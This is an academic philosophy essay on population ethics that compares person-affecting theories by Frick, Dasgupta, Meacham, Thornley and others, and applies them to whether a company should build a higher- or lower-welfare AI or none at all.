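In *Lives and well-being* (1988), the economist Partha Dasgupta reached similar verdicts for a different reason. He argued that non-existence is not a state a person could be in, so choices that affect how many people exist are different in kind from other choices. We therefore shouldn't expect a single ethical ranking of all the outcomes.

In a rule based on his later work, you choose in two stages:

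1. Compare outcomes that contain the same number of people, and discard any that is worse than another.
2. Among those that remain, choose whichever is best for the people who will exist whatever you do.

With A, A+ and B available, you discard A+ because B is better, then choose A over B because the first ten billion are better off in A. With P, Q and R, you discard Q and may choose either P or R. With N, H and L, you discard L and may choose either N or H.

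A review of one of his books, *Partha Dasgupta. Time and the Generations*, describes the theory he now calls Generation-Relative Utilitarianism, on which you decide as a potential parent would. The comparison fits the two stages well, since couples may stay childless because they prefer it, but if they do have a child, they can't treat its welfare as unimportant.

The order of the stages matters. Suppose the first ten billion have 81 in A+. If you began by asking what is best for them, you would choose A+ without asking whether the second ten billion could have been better off. Frick's theory helps to explain why the question about the extra people comes first. The reasons in his theory are conditional on creating someone, so before deciding whether to create people, you need to know what you would have reason to do for them if you did.

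Dasgupta's rule is also more fragile. Suppose B contained one more person, also at 65. A+ and B would no longer have the same number of people, so the first stage wouldn't discard A+. If the first ten billion had 81 in A+, you would then have to choose A+ under the rule, only because B had one person more than twenty billion. On Frick's theory, the extra person gives you no reason either way, and the others still give you the same reason to choose B over A+.

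In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Christopher Meacham proposes that we should choose whichever available outcome has the smallest total harm. The harm to a person in an outcome is the difference between their welfare there and their highest welfare in any available outcome, counting non-existence as zero. People who don't exist in an outcome suffer no harm in it.

If we count one person from each group in Parfit's case, the total harm in A is 0. In B it is 15, because the person from the first group falls 15 short of 80. In A+ it is 25, because the person from the second group falls 25 short of 65. Meacham's rule therefore also puts A ahead of B and B ahead of A+. If B is unavailable, nobody in A+ could have had a better life, so the harm there is 0 and you may choose either A or A+. In Francis's case, the total harm is 100 in both P and R, and 590 billion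 in Q.

H and L are different individuals, so Meacham proposes a way of pairing up people across outcomes for moral purposes. If we pair H with L, creating L does 40 units of harm, and creating H or nobody does none.

His rule can be too restrictive about having children, though. Suppose a woman could remain childless at 50, have a child at 90 and stay at 50 herself, or have the same child at 100 and fall to 30. The harm is 0 if she has no child, 10 if the child has 90, and 20 if the child has 100. The rule would therefore require her to remain childless, even though a child at 90 would have a wonderful life and she would be no worse off. Frick's questions give a more sensible answer. If she has the child, she may surely keep the 20 units rather than give the child another 10, and then there is no reason either for or against having it.

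### Outcomes that never happen

Parfit thought it obvious that how two outcomes compare can't depend on whether a third, which will never happen, could have happened. This is the most natural objection to Frick's claims about menus. If we choose between A and A+, and nobody ever brings about B, it is hard to see how the mere possibility of B could have made A+ worse.

Frick accepts that the objection would be unanswerable if the goodness of an outcome were a fixed amount that existed before our reasons for choosing it. But he thinks our reasons for choosing between two outcomes often depend on a third. He gives an example based on one by Frances Kamm. A runaway trolley is heading towards five people. You could let it kill them, or save them by throwing a bystander, Peter, onto the track, which would paralyse him. Many people think you shouldn't use Peter in this way.

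A third option is to divert the trolley towards Peter, killing him and saving the five, which many people think is permissible. If you would otherwise do that, it may become permissible to throw Peter onto the track instead, because he would rather be paralysed than dead. You then have more reason to throw him than to let the five die, though you had less reason to do so before you could divert the trolley, and you don't divert it in either case.

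The example makes it plausible that reasons depend on which options are available, but it doesn't show that value does. Someone could agree about what to do with the trolley and still insist that five deaths are worse than one man's paralysis, whatever the other options are. Frick needs his account of "better" to draw a conclusion about which outcome is better, and Parfit's objection is a reason to doubt that account.

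One could satisfy Parfit's principle by treating A+ when B is available and A+ when B is unavailable as two different outcomes. Adding B would then replace the outcomes with new ones rather than change how they compare. Frick rejects this because it would make the principle true of any ranking, and so leave it without content.

### Whether Q treats anybody unjustly

Francis's case is a harder one for Frick than the Mere Addition Paradox. In A+, the extra people have half as much as everybody else, so it is easy to believe that they have a complaint when B is available, whereas in Q everyone has 41.

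Elliott Thornley, a critic of person-affecting views, thinks that creating the ten billion people in Q does them no serious injustice, since they have the same good lives as everyone else. Any injustice doesn't seem serious enough to make us choose P, where they don't exist and the hundred are worse off. Q does harm them if "harm" means leaving people worse off than they could have been, but Thornley points out that this isn't the word's ordinary meaning. If you could give a stranger nothing, £10 or £11, and you give £10, you have harmed the stranger only in that technical sense.

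Frick has a partial answer. Q is worse than R even without an appeal to injustice, since in R the ten billion would gain 59 each and the hundred would lose only 1 each. He needs injustice, or something like it, to explain why Q is no longer better than P. He could say that when R is available, the hundred can get their extra unit only by denying 59 to each of the ten billion, so they have no fair claim to it. That is an objection to Q, but if you choose P, the hundred lose the same unit and nobody gains anything, so it is hard to see why their claim should stop counting in favour of Q over P.

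Someone who makes claims only about what we may do can say that we may choose P or R but not Q, and that this doesn't show which outcomes are better. They could even agree with Francis that R is better than P and still hold that we have no duty to bring R about. Frick can't accept both claims, because on his account R is better than P only if we have more reason to bring it about, and he denies that the happiness of the ten billion gives us such a reason.

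## A third option that changes which of the others is allowed

Anyone who makes claims only about what we may do still has to explain why adding an option can change which of the others are allowed. Some changes like this are familiar from ordinary decisions, while others look like mistakes, and we need to work out which kind each population case involves.

### Amy, Bobby or both

Elliott Thornley has pressed the menu-dependence objection to narrow views hardest. In *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, which he posted online as EJT (2024), he starts with a choice between creating Amy, whose life would be barely good, and creating Bobby, whose life would be wonderful. On a narrow view, either choice is permissible. He then adds a third option and calls the new case Expanded Non-Identity.

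| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | does not exist |
| Bobby alone | does not exist | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

A narrow view has to say which of these you may choose, and every answer has a cost:

- **You may still create Amy alone.** But creating both would be better for Amy, would give Bobby a good life and would leave the two of them equally well off.
- **You may create both.** But Bobby then has 10 when he could have had 100, and all there is to set against his loss is a mediocre life for Amy. We can also raise Bobby's welfare in the second option as high as we like, which makes this answer harder and harder to believe.
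- **You may only create Bobby alone.** Then the offer of creating both has made it wrong to create Amy alone, although creating both is itself wrong.

The last answer implies that adding an option can make it wrong to choose something you could previously choose, even though the new option is also wrong. Thornley calls this principle Losers Can Dislodge Winners. He compares it to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie when the choice is between apple and blueberry. The waiter returns to say there is also cherry, and Morgenbesser replies, "In that case, I'll have the blueberry." If losers can dislodge winners, a waiter could restrict what a customer may order by offering things that it would be wrong to order, and could lift the restriction by taking them off the menu.

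Frick avoids this trilemma because his Selection Requirement already favours Bobby over Amy when they are the only two options. Adding the option of creating both doesn't change this, because there is a reason to give Bobby 100 rather than 10 and no reason to create Amy. So creating Bobby alone is right with or without the third option.

However, wide views like Frick's face another problem, which Thornley calls Two-Shot Non-Identity. You first decide whether to create Amy at 1, and later decide whether to create Bobby at 100. Each choice on its own is between a good life and nobody, so you may go either way. But if you create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, you bring about the outcome that a wide view forbids when you choose between them in a single decision. Suppose one lever creates Amy and another prevents Bobby from existing. If you may pull one and then the other, then tying them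 together so that you must pull both or neither makes it wrong to pull both. If you may not pull the second after pulling the first, then whether you may decline to create Bobby depends on what you did in the past, possibly decades ago. Every wide view has to accept one of these two kinds of dependence, and Thornley argues that neither the tying of levers nor the distant past matters to anyone whose interests are at stake.

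### Rules about larger and smaller menus

Economists who study choice have names for the different ways in which verdicts can shift between menus. The two best-known conditions come from Amartya Sen:

- **Contraction.** If you may choose something from a menu, you may also choose it from any smaller menu that still includes it.
- **Expansion.** If you may choose either of two things from a menu, then on any larger menu you may choose both of them or neither.

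Both conditions hold for anything we can rank on one scale. The fastest sprinter in the world is also the fastest in her own country. If two sprinters tie for fastest in their country, either both are the fastest in the world or neither is.

Stewart's *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics* adds a third condition, Aizerman's axiom. Under this axiom, removing impermissible options doesn't make another impermissible option permissible. This is Thornley's complaint about the waiter in another form. If creating Amy alone is wrong on the full menu, it should still be wrong after we remove the option of creating both, which is also wrong.

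Frick also writes of contraction and expansion consistency, but he applies the terms to what is better, not to what you may choose. For him, contraction consistency means that if one outcome is better than another on a large menu, it is still better on any smaller menu that includes both. Expansion consistency means the same for moving from a small menu to a large one. He says his solution to the Mere Addition Paradox violates contraction consistency, because A is better than A+ when B is available but not when B is unavailable. In terms of what you may choose, the same solution satisfies Sen's contraction condition and violates Sen's expansion condition. Francis's case violates expansion consistency in Frick's sense but contraction consistency in Sen's.

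### Three degrees of menu-dependence

The conditions separate three cases that people tend to lump together. The first is N, H and L. The second is the Mere Addition Paradox, where the extra people are absent (A), worse off than the others (A+) or equal to them (B). The third is Francis's case, where ten billion extra people are absent (P), at 41 (Q) or at 100 (R). The verdicts below follow from Frick's theory if we assume that it is wrong to act against the balance of reasons.

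| Options | Choosing from two | Choosing from three | Condition violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, H, L | N or H; N or L; H over L | N or H | Expansion |
| A, A+, B | A or A+; A over B; B over A+ | A | Expansion and Aizerman's axiom |
| P, Q, R | Q over P; R over Q; P or R | P or R | Contraction |

Adding H to a choice between N and L rules out L but not N, which violates the expansion condition. But that condition is compelling only if we can rank all the options on one scale. If Sartre's student hears of a safer crossing to Britain, he would be foolish to take the dangerous one, but he may still stay with his mother. The safer crossing doesn't change how staying with her compares with joining the war. The dangerous crossing is a bad choice because a better crossing is available.

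The same explanation works for L. H is better than L, and N is neither better nor worse than either of them. If you may choose any option unless a better one is available, then L is allowed when the only alternative is N but wrong when H is also available. The comparisons between the outcomes can stay the same on every menu, even though what you may choose changes. H is itself an option you may choose, so L isn't ruled out by an option that would be wrong to choose.

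Stewart discusses a similar case of Parfit's, in which a couple could have no child, a child with a mild disability, or the same child without the disability. It might be plausible that the couple may have the child with the disability when their only alternative is no child, but not when they could have the same child without the disability. Many theories rule out this pattern, but it satisfies both contraction and Aizerman's axiom.

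Together, those two conditions are equivalent to what Stewart calls path independence, which says that if you narrow down a list of options in stages, keeping everything permissible at each stage, you get the same result whatever order you follow. Any set of verdicts with this property can be reproduced by taking a set of acceptable rankings and allowing whatever comes top on at least one of them. For the three options, two rankings are enough, H above L above N and N above H above L. Rabinowicz's model gives the first ranking for a low threshold and the second for a high one, so his account of parity exactly matches the verdicts about permission.

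The shift is harder to defend in the case of A, A+ and B. Frick's solution to the paradox permits you to choose A+ when the only alternative is A, but not when B is also available, even though B is itself wrong because A is better. It therefore implies that losers can dislodge winners. The paradox has the same structure as Expanded Non-Identity, with A corresponding to Bobby alone, A+ to Amy alone and B to both. Frick's wide view avoids letting losers dislodge winners in Thornley's example, but his solution to the paradox still allows it.

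The order in which you consider the options now matters too. If you compare A with B first, you discard B, and then you may choose A or A+. If you compare A+ with B first, you discard A+, and then you must choose A. Stewart proves that anyone who keeps the ethical judgments that make up the paradox has to violate path independence, the requirement that this order not affect the choice. He takes the result as a reason to doubt those judgments, since the order seems ethically arbitrary and anyone who controls it could manipulate the decision.

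Frick reasonably replies that deciding against B doesn't make B unavailable, so the extra people in A+ would still have their complaint. His two questions avoid the mistake of comparing A with A+ as if B were no longer available.

P, Q and R is the worst of the three cases. You must choose Q over P when they are the only options, but adding R makes P permissible. This violates contraction, which one writer quoted by Stewart calls "the mother of all choice consistency conditions". If Morgenbesser preferred apple to blueberry, then blueberry became the right order only when there was a third pie. The pie story therefore resembles Francis's case more than it resembles Expanded Non-Identity, where Bobby alone is permissible all along.

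No fixed set of comparisons between pairs could produce these verdicts. If Q always beats P and R always beats Q, then R is the only one of the three that nothing beats. You could accept that and say that you must choose R whenever Q is also available. But then you would have to create ten billion happy people although nobody else would be any better off than in P, and the availability of Q would make P wrong even though choosing Q would also be wrong. Alternatively, you could deny that you must choose Q over P. The verdicts on P, Q and R would then match those on N, L and H and violate only the expansion condition, but neutrality would be greedy again. A defender of neutrality must accept one of these three results, and greediness does the least damage to the consistency of our choices.

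### What could justify the shifts

Frick relies mainly on Frances Kamm's trolley case, in which throwing Peter onto the track becomes permissible because you would otherwise divert the trolley and kill him. He says ordinary morality has many similar cases. Kamm's case violates Sen's contraction condition, since you may throw Peter when there are three options but not when the only alternative is to let the five die. So if most people are right about Peter, you can violate even this condition without being confused.

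How far this helps depends on why the third option matters. In Kamm's case, if you don't throw Peter, he dies when the third option is available and walks away unharmed when it isn't. In the Mere Addition Paradox, B has no such effect, because A is better than B and so nobody would bring B about if A+ were unavailable. B matters only because the extra people in A+ can complain that they didn't get it. In Francis's case, a complaint against Q isn't enough, because it explains why Q becomes wrong but not why P becomes permissible.

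This suggests basing the whole account on complaints, which exist only when something better was available. Thornley examines two such theories in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*. On Joe Horton's theory, you have a complaint about an act if you exist after it, you didn't consent to it, and some alternative would have been better for you. The complaint counts as a reasonable objection only if the alternative meets further conditions, one of which is roughly that nobody could reasonably object to the alternative.

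Horton applies this to a choice between creating nobody, creating Amy at 1 and creating Amy at 100. Amy at 1 has a complaint only if you could have created her at 100. Creating nobody is permissible either way, because then nobody exists to complain. This naturally explains why a new option can rule out one of the others and not both. But it works only because the same Amy could have had 100. L could never have had H's life, so L has no complaint if you create L instead of H, and a theory based only on complaints permits creating L. To forbid it, Frick has to appeal to his claim that we have reason to regret L's lower welfare in absolute terms.

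Theories based on complaints also run into Thornley's trilemma. Horton's theory permits creating Amy alone at 1 even when you could create Amy and Bobby at 49 each, if a third option would give Bobby 100. Amy would prefer 49, but creating both at 49 is wrong because Bobby could reasonably object that he could have had 100. With that alternative ruled out, leaving Amy at 1 is permissible. On this theory, adding an impermissible option doesn't make a permissible one wrong, but the theory allows an option that is worse than an available alternative for the only person in it.

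Abelard Podgorski's theory treats a decision as a tournament between pairs of options. One option defeats another if it leaves less unanswered complaint, and the positive welfare of extra people can answer complaints. An option is wrong only if some other option defeats both it and everything it defeats. In Expanded Non-Identity, creating Bobby alone defeats creating both people, and creating both defeats creating Amy alone. But creating Bobby alone doesn't defeat creating Amy alone, since neither Amy nor Bobby would have a complaint, so creating both at 10 each remains permissible.

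Thornley shows that this theory can violate contraction too. Suppose you can create Amy alone at 100, or Amy at 0 and Bobby at 2. You must choose the first option. Now suppose you can also create Bobby alone at 1. The second option defeats this new one, because Bobby is slightly better off, but the first option doesn't defeat it. So you may now choose the second option and leave Amy at 0, only because you could also have created Bobby alone with a slightly worse life. This result is much stranger than the one in Kamm's case, because the new option does nothing to justify Amy's loss.

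Michael St. Jules, who is sympathetic to narrow views, has a different answer to the pie story. He argues that anyone with information that bears on your decision can force you to reconsider by revealing it, and the waiter has private information about which options are available. If being forced to reconsider were objectionable in itself, it would be objectionable to change your mind on learning that a pie contained nuts. He also thinks Morgenbesser's reply seems absurd mainly because we can't imagine his reason for it, whereas a narrow view supplies a reason in the case of Amy and Bobby.

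The second point is the better one. News about nuts gives you information about the pie you ordered, but learning that you could create both Amy and Bobby gives you no new information about either life on its own. Amy would still have 1 and Bobby would still have 100. The news is relevant only if the reason for choosing between them depends on what else you could have done, which Thornley doubts. So the reply defends people who already accept reasons of this kind, but it doesn't answer Thornley's doubt about them.

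### A path of permissible swaps

Even the mildest kind of menu-dependence can cause trouble when you make several choices in a row. Suppose you have arranged to create H.

1. Somebody offers you a small payment to create nobody instead. You may choose N over H, so you accept.
2. Later you get another small payment offer, this time to create L. You may choose L over N, so you accept again.

Neither step was wrong, but you have ended up creating L, the only option that was wrong when all three were available, even though you could have kept H. Path independence doesn't prevent this, because it requires you to keep every permissible option until the end, and you gave up H after the first step.

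*Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*, a 2022 online post, extends the path into a loop. In its example, Alice doesn't exist in World 1, is slightly happy in World 2 and is very happy in World 3. You accept one cent to move from World 1 to World 2, because creating happy people is neutral. You pay a dollar to move to World 3, because making an existing person happier is good. Then you accept one cent to return to World 1, having lost 98 cents overall. Giving a little weight to creating happy people doesn't solve the problem. If Alice's very happy life is worth 2 units and you count only a tenth of that when deciding whether to create her, you will pay 1 unit to move her from slightly happy to very happy, then accept half a unit to give up her existence.

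The loop is a bigger problem for Frick than for Rabinowicz. For Rabinowicz, N is on a par with both H and L, and a cent is usually too little to make one of two options on a par better than the other, so his agent may refuse the first trade. For Frick, there is no reason either way about creating Alice, so a cent for somebody who already exists is enough to decide the choice. He can't easily give this up, because it also keeps his kind of neutrality from being greedy.

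His best defence is that a sensible agent looks ahead. If you know that both offers are coming, you choose at the start between three plans, which end in H, N and L. You may follow either of the plans that end in H and N, but not the one that ends in L. The 2022 post restricts its argument to agents who follow a "local" rule and ignore their own future choices. It concedes that a rule for choosing whole plans could avoid the loop, but says such rules would probably have other problems.

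This kind of planning is quite ordinary. One commenter on the post imagines someone whose first choice is to have a child and be a mediocre parent, whose second is to have no child, and whose last is to do the hard work of being a good parent. Once the child exists, the parent ought to do the hard work, so a person who knows this can see that mediocre parenting isn't really an option and may decide to stay childless. Though another commenter finds it unreasonable for an ethical view to make people frustrate their own future choices, people who are wary of a commitment they would feel bound to honour plan in the same way, and we don't usually think them irrational. St. Jules suggests that holders of narrow views should plan ahead too. If they are choosing between Amy and Bobby and suspect that an offer to create both may follow, they have a reason to choose Bobby now.

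Looking ahead won't keep you from choosing L if you change your mind halfway, because once you have given up H, only N and L are left, and nothing about that choice by itself counts against L. So you also need to stick to your plan or remember what you turned down. A simple rule would be never to accept an option worse than one you have already refused. This blocks the second swap, since L is worse than H.

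But the rule is too strict if we apply it across a person's whole life. EJT imagines a friend who is thinking of having a child and asks for your advice. If the friend once declined to have a child who would have been even happier, the rule forbids having this one, however wonderful its life would be. Nobody would advise the friend against having the child for that reason. The friend made two separate decisions years apart, whereas someone who gives up H in order to collect two payments and create L makes one decision in two steps.

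A wide view can therefore make it wrong to create L if you gave up H knowing that the offer of L would follow, but permissible if the offer came as a surprise. Thornley replies that the verdict about the friend still seems wrong if the friend foresaw both opportunities, and that this view still makes permissibility depend on the past. It does, but past choices matter elsewhere in morality too. Whether you may stay at home tomorrow depends on whether you promised to walk a neighbour's dog, and Frick models his whole theory on promises. The comparison with promises is limited, though, because a broken promise lets down the person you made it to. When you decline to create Bobby after creating Amy, it is hard to say who has been let down, since Amy loses nothing and Bobby never exists.

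The friend's case is more awkward when the choice is foreseen. Someone who could have a very happy child at twenty-five, but expects to be able to have a slightly less happy one at thirty-five, seems free to wait. Frick can say that waiting usually benefits the parent, and that this benefit outweighs a small difference between the children. If the difference were large and waiting did not benefit the parent, the case would look much more like Clare's in reverse, and it would be less clear that the friend had done nothing wrong.

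## No AI, a higher-welfare AI or a lower-welfare AI at the same cost

The parent's interests complicate the friend's case, but a choice about creating an AI can avoid that complication. Suppose a company can build nothing (N), an AI whose life would have a welfare of 80 (H), or one whose life would have a welfare of 40 (L). H and L cost the same to build and run, do the same work equally well, and earn just enough to cover their costs, so nobody who already exists gains or loses from the company's choice.

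People disagree about whether any AI system has welfare, or ever could. The case assumes that H and L would.

Under Frick's three requirements, the company may build nothing or build H, but it shouldn't build L. Frick's dissertation and Pummer's paper are about creating people, so the verdicts on AI designs here are inferences from their principles.

### Designing a mind's welfare

Parents have little control over how readily their child will feel joy or pain, but an AI developer might have a great deal of control over how readily an AI does. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe several ways to create "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more welfare than humans do from the same resources.

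A designer could change the balance of pleasure and pain. Evolution shaped human feelings to promote reproduction, so eating gives us less pleasure once we are full, and most things we repeat become boring. It may also have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal improves that chance as much. A digital mind needn't share these limits. Computer chips also have clock speeds millions of times higher than the firing rates of neurons, so a digital mind with enough hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. And if welfare consists in getting what you want, a designer could create a mind whose wants are easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. The gap between H and L could therefore be much larger than the gap between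 80 and 40.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that many people who value good new lives would see failing to create beings with such lives as a catastrophe. Someone who accepts Narveson's slogan would see nothing wrong with it. Shulman and Bostrom also mention a view on which we needn't fill the future with happy beings but must keep its total welfare above zero. On that view, if other developers had already created large numbers of miserable AIs, the company might have to build H to offset their suffering. On Frick's theory it wouldn't, because H's happiness never counts in favour of creating H, and creating H would do nothing for the AIs that suffer.

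Bostrom and Shulman's later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), very tentatively proposes several principles for creating AIs. Under these principles, anyone who creates an AI with moral status must consider its welfare, including both the original developer and whoever later starts up a particular copy. If an AI can judge whether it was good to be created, its makers should design and treat it so that it is likely to approve. They should also avoid creating a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve, because a developer could engineer the approval. Governments should prevent the creation of minds that wouldn't have "adequately good lives", whether because of their own nature or how people would treat them.

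These principles are close to Frick's Threshold Requirement. The company can comply with all of them by building nothing, but probably also by building L, whose life would be well worth living and who might well approve of having been created. An accompanying remark about suffering comes closer to comparing designs. According to this remark, some limited harms to computer characters might be justified where similar harms to humans or animals would be, but there may be fewer such cases, since it may be easier to create digital minds that achieve the same goals without suffering. So the option of a better design, such as H, can remove a justification for using a worse one, such as L.

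Developers have done little about this so far. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, report that Anthropic had assessed the welfare of one of its models, published the results in the document released with the model, and started a research programme on model welfare. They knew of no other leading AI company that had publicly acknowledged that current methods might produce digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The experts they surveyed were split on whether developers would create such minds deliberately or as by-products of other work. A company that created one by accident might unknowingly choose the lower-welfare AI over the higher-welfare one.

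### A moratorium as the option of building nothing

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists in early 2025. The median respondent gave a 90 per cent probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 50 per cent probability that someone will have created one by 2050. The survey probably overrepresents people who take the idea seriously, because Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds.

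One question was whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, leaving aside whether anyone could enforce it. A moratorium amounts to choosing N on a large scale for a limited time. On a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), the median answer was 5 and the most common was 6. Of the 65 people who answered, 8 thought a moratorium would be bad.

Most of the arguments on both sides don't depend on whether creating a happy mind makes the world better. Supporters of a pause said it would give people time to learn how to design happier digital minds. That is a conditional reason, since it concerns how well the minds would fare if anyone created them. Opponents worried that computing power would build up during a pause, and huge numbers of digital minds might then arrive suddenly, before institutions were ready. That argument is also partly about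 how the minds would fare once they existed. Frick and Broome could agree on how to weigh these two arguments while disagreeing about whether happy people are worth creating.

One argument against a moratorium does depend on that question. Some opponents feared that a temporary ban might become permanent, which would be a major loss if the existence of digital minds would be a great moral good. Anyone who accepts Frick's theory of the procreation asymmetry has to reject this argument so far as it rests on the minds' own happiness, although existing people might still lose something from a permanent ban.

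### One mind or two

Clare's two possible children are clearly different people, because they would grow from different cells. It is much harder to say whether H and L are two minds. The company might train one model and choose between two settings for how strongly it feels frustration, train two models from scratch, or build two versions that share most of their training. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether even an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same one. Some of the survey's respondents raised similar doubts about programs that run in parallel, merge or lose their memories, or lie dormant for long periods.

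Frick can choose between H and L without settling whether they are the same mind. If they are, his Maximization Requirement favours H, and if they aren't, his Selection Requirement does. He combines the two requirements into a single principle about creating one person at either of two welfare levels, which he says holds in both cases.

The principle assumes that the company would create the same number of minds either way. Bostrom and Shulman think that running a program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once. If the company would run H once and L a thousand times, it would have to compare one mind at 80 with a thousand at 40. Frick's requirements compare one new life with another, so they don't settle that choice.

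Whether H and L are the same mind also affects what is wrong with building L. If they are the same, L can complain that it could have had 80. Otherwise L has no complaint, and on Frick's theory the company acts against a good reason but wrongs nobody.

In theories based only on complaints, such as Joe Horton's, whether the company may build L depends on this difference. A company could then avoid criticism by training its two models from scratch instead of adjusting one, even if the resulting AI would be just as happy either way. The engineering method seems irrelevant to whether the company should have built the happier AI, and an advantage of Frick's theory is that it treats the method as irrelevant.

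Pummer also treats the two possibilities differently. He thinks there is a reason to make the same person happier, but his permitting reasons alone would let the company build L whenever L was a different mind and would suffer no more than H. He avoids that result in most cases by adding that happiness can silence reasons, meaning it can reduce or remove their force. Suppose H's life would contain 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and L's 60 and 20. The suffering in each life is a reason not to create it. H's extra 40 units of happiness silence much of the reason against creating H, but nothing silences the reason against creating L rather than H. So the company must choose H if it builds either.

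This works only if there is some suffering for the happiness to silence. If H had 80 units of happiness, L had 40 and neither suffered, the company could permissibly build either, provided they were different minds. Pummer defends this verdict by arguing that we can't rely on our intuitions about such lives, because we find it hard to imagine a human life without even mild boredom. His example is a woman who comes into existence as an adult on an uninhabited planet, enjoys food and mathematics, and never feels down.

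A life without suffering is a remote possibility for human beings, but it might be an ordinary design for an AI if Shulman and Bostrom are right that digital minds could avoid the painful parts of human life. The company would then have to build H if both minds had one unit of suffering, but would be allowed to build L if neither had any. It is hard to see why a tiny and equal amount of suffering in both lives should make that difference.

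### A menu with no best design

Once you have kept a promise completely, you can't satisfy it any better, but Frick points out that welfare has no such limit. So suppose the company could build designs with welfare levels of 80, 90, 100 and so on without end, all at the same cost.

For every design on this menu, Frick's requirements favour another over it. If it is wrong to build a design when a better one costs no more, then every design is wrong and the company may only build nothing. This is an odd result for a theory that was meant to leave us free to create a happy being or not. Nothing counts in favour of N, and any of these designs would be permissible if it were the only one, so the company has to build nothing only because it has the other designs to choose from.

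Other theories also have problems here. If we had to maximise total welfare, every option would be wrong, including N. Pummer discusses a case in which three options beat one another in a cycle. One reply he considers is that when every option loses to another, we may choose the one that loses by the smallest margin. But that wouldn't help Frick, because no option beats N.

Real menus are finite. A company can afford only so much computation, and Shulman and Bostrom expect that speeding up a mind will become steadily more expensive as hardware approaches the limits of technology. If minds gain welfare by having longer subjective lives, there will be a best design for any given budget. That is less clear if welfare consists in satisfied wants. If wanting there to be at least fourteen stars makes a mind better off, a designer could add a want for at least fifteen, then sixteen, at almost no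 cost. Some philosophers think that pointless wants don't contribute to welfare, and this example suggests that they are right.

A finite menu can still cause problems if it improves over time. Suppose the company's best design gets better by 10 each year, and waiting makes nobody worse off. Clare had to wait two months, but if the company expected its designs to keep improving for twenty years, from 80 to 280, it would have to build nothing until then. The argument that a moratorium would give us time to design happier minds has the same form and needs a limit for the same reason.

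In practice, better designs take effort, and Frick can appeal to this, since on his view the reason to make a life better may weaken as the life improves. Suppose the reason to raise a design's welfare from 40 to 50 has a strength of 16, and the reason for each further step of 10 is half as strong as the one before. If the effort of each step counts against it with a strength of 1.5, the company should improve the design to 80 and may then stop, because the reason for the next step has a strength of only 1. But this doesn't help him if better designs take no extra effort. Frick says that there is always some reason to make a being better off still, and even a very weak reason is decisive if nothing opposes it.

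Another solution is to say that some designs are good enough. Bostrom and Shulman imply something like this when they ask for lives that are adequately good. Pummer considers a view on which we have a reason not to create any life with less than 50 years of happiness, because it falls short of a standard. He objects that this view counts against far too many harmless acts. Suppose that opening your fridge would also create Amy, who would enjoy one contented day and die peacefully. If falling so far short of the standard counted heavily against creating her, opening the fridge would be wrong, which seems absurd.

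This objection doesn't apply to a conditional version of the standard, which rules out a design only if it falls below the standard and the company could build a better one at the same cost. You may then open the fridge, because you can't create anyone with a better life. With the standard at 70, the company may build the design at 80, any of the better ones, or nothing, but it may not build L instead of H. The drawback is that the company may build the design at 80 even when it could build one at 1,000 at no extra cost. It is also hard to know where to set the standard. Pummer notes that some philosophers use a normal human life, but there is no normal AI life to use in the same way.

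The idea that reasons weaken suggests a way to choose the level. If each step is half as strong as the one before, the four steps from 40 to 80 have a combined strength of 30, while the infinitely many steps above 80 have a combined strength of only 2. So the reason to prefer a better design to the one at 80 is slight, however happy the resulting AI would be. Frick sometimes permits acting against the stronger reason, so he could say that the company may ignore a reason this slight but not one with a strength of 30.

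This is the most promising reply, but it depends on how quickly the reasons weaken. If the steps above 80 had strengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total would grow without limit, and whatever design you chose, there would again be an overwhelming reason to prefer another. Frick doesn't say how quickly he expects the reasons to weaken.

### When a design might turn out badly

Developers don't know how good a life the minds they design would have. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed disagreed about whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall, though they leaned slightly towards positive. Optimists expected that developers would design the minds to be happy and that the minds could modify themselves. Pessimists pointed to neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training.

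Suppose the company has just one design, with a 90 per cent chance of a welfare of 80 and a 10 per cent chance of −50. Its expected welfare is 72 − 5, or 67. The company has a strong reason to avoid creating a miserable being but no reason to create a happy one, so the risk of misery counts against building the AI and nothing counts in favour. The company should therefore choose N, and the same would be true even if the chance of misery were one in a million. Since no developer can rule out misery completely, it would be wrong to create any AI that could have welfare unless somebody else would benefit enough.

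Some people also object to having children on the ground that any suffering in a life counts against creating it. Frick replies by comparing life to a tennis match. A professional who plays an amateur will be embarrassed if he loses but gains no glory if he wins, so he has a reason not to play if he would lose but no reason to play just because he would win. It doesn't follow that every point he loses counts against playing, because he can lose some points and still win. Frick thinks the good things in a life likewise cancel the reason that the bad things would otherwise give us not to create it.

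McMahan found it strikingly ad hoc to give happiness this cancelling role while denying that it is a reason to create anyone. Frick replies that both claims follow from his account of why welfare matters. Even if he is right, the comparison doesn't help with cases involving risk. If the professional had a 10 per cent chance of losing, he would have a reason not to play. He would have no reason to play unless the match raised money for charity or had some other point.

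Frick argues that if the same being could have turned out happy or unhappy, we could justify the risk to an unlucky one by telling it that creating it was very likely to benefit it. The chance of happiness then makes the gamble permissible without being a reason to take it. Pummer reaches the same conclusion using permitting reasons, which can justify an act without requiring it. In his example, Amy has a 99 per cent chance of 60 years of happiness and a 1 per cent chance of six months of suffering. The risk is a weak reason not to create her, and the likely happiness is a strong permitting reason that outweighs it. For the company's design, these arguments no longer favour N, so the company may build the AI or build nothing.

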